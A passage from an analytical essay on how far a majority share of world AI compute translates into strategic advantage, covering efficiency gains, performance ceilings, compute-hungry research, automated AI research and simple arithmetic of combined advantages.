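- The performance effect means that each actor can train a better model for the same money.

Suppose one developer can use 100 units of compute for training and another can use 10. If efficiency rises tenfold for both, the smaller one can build what used to be the best model in the world. But the larger one can now build what would once have taken 1,000 units, so the ratio is still ten to one. Developers that invest heavily in compute therefore tend to discover each new capability first, including dangerous ones, and can stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

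In the model, everyone has equal access to better methods, keeps spending the same amount, and can use only the AI models they train themselves. In reality, the largest developers have increased their spending faster and kept some methods secret, which widens the gap. Open-weight releases narrow the gap by giving small actors a strong model for the cost of running it.

The value of a performance lead depends on the task. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from spending more on it. Where such ceilings exist, smaller actors catch up. In zero-sum contests such as high-speed trading, a slightly better model can win nearly everything. Cyberattacks and military planning may be more like trading than digit recognition. If so,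 the largest holder of compute keeps its advantage even when the second-best model is very good.

When models are near a performance ceiling, having more compute can still decide the outcome. If two actors have equally good systems for finding security flaws, the one with more chips can search more software and defend more networks. But some technologies favor the attacker, and Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even much better AI might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. A majority of compute would offer little protection in that case.

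### Does software progress need more chips?

A minority holder can't rely on better software for long if finding it takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI thinks it does, because researchers have to test whether a promising method still works in larger models, and most of the compute that AI developers buy goes to experiments. By Patel's figures, the leading labs use half of their compute for research, even though serving customers can earn them far more than the compute costs. They would have little reason to give up so much revenue if their research didn't need that compute.

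That shows that more compute is valuable for research, but not that progress is impossible without it. DeepSeek made important improvements with few chips, and Epoch AI notes that scarcity pushes developers to be efficient. AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment by choosing better ones. Forethought takes this possibility seriously and warns that automated research could dramatically accelerate progress, putting the first project to achieve this acceleration far ahead of the others.

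How much a smaller share of compute slows research depends heavily on how easily researchers can substitute for chips. An actor with 20% of the world's compute, facing a united 80%, has a quarter of its rival's compute. If research speed is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers and compute, the smaller side would move at half its rival's speed with the same number of equally good researchers, and would match it with four times as many. But if every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to be useful, extra researchers would only wait for chips, as the copies of Agent-4 do in *AI 2027*.

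Automating AI research makes it harder for a developer with less compute to keep up, because automated researchers need chips too. A company with a quarter of the compute can't easily run four times as many automated researchers unless its software is already much more efficient. Epoch AI expects that large developers will be able to run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. A small developer's best chance is therefore probably a breakthrough that it can find with little compute, keep secret and use quickly.

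### When a majority matters

A majority of compute matters most in a long contest that depends on how much AI labor each side can run, such as economic growth or defending many computer networks. Software also has to spread quickly enough that no one stays far ahead, and the smaller holders have to be able to work together. Under those conditions, chips are a reasonable measure of strength, and the others can't match a holder of more than half even by combining.

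A majority of world compute matters much less in a race that someone only has to win once. A small group that gains control of a government's weapons doesn't need to outproduce the rest of the world, at least not immediately. A majority also doesn't matter much if the leader's software is several times better, or if everyone else is divided.

Several small advantages can also combine into a large one. Suppose an actor's software is 1.5 times as efficient as its rivals', and it puts all of its compute into a contest while they put in half of theirs. Each of its chips then counts as three of theirs, so it can match all of them combined with 25% of world compute. If they also couldn't pool their chips, it could win with less.

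By the same arithmetic, a majority holder can lose to a smaller rival. If an owner of 60% of the world's chips rented out two-thirds of them, it would have only 20% of the world's compute for its own use. With equally good software, it would lose a race to a rival that had 25% and used all of it.
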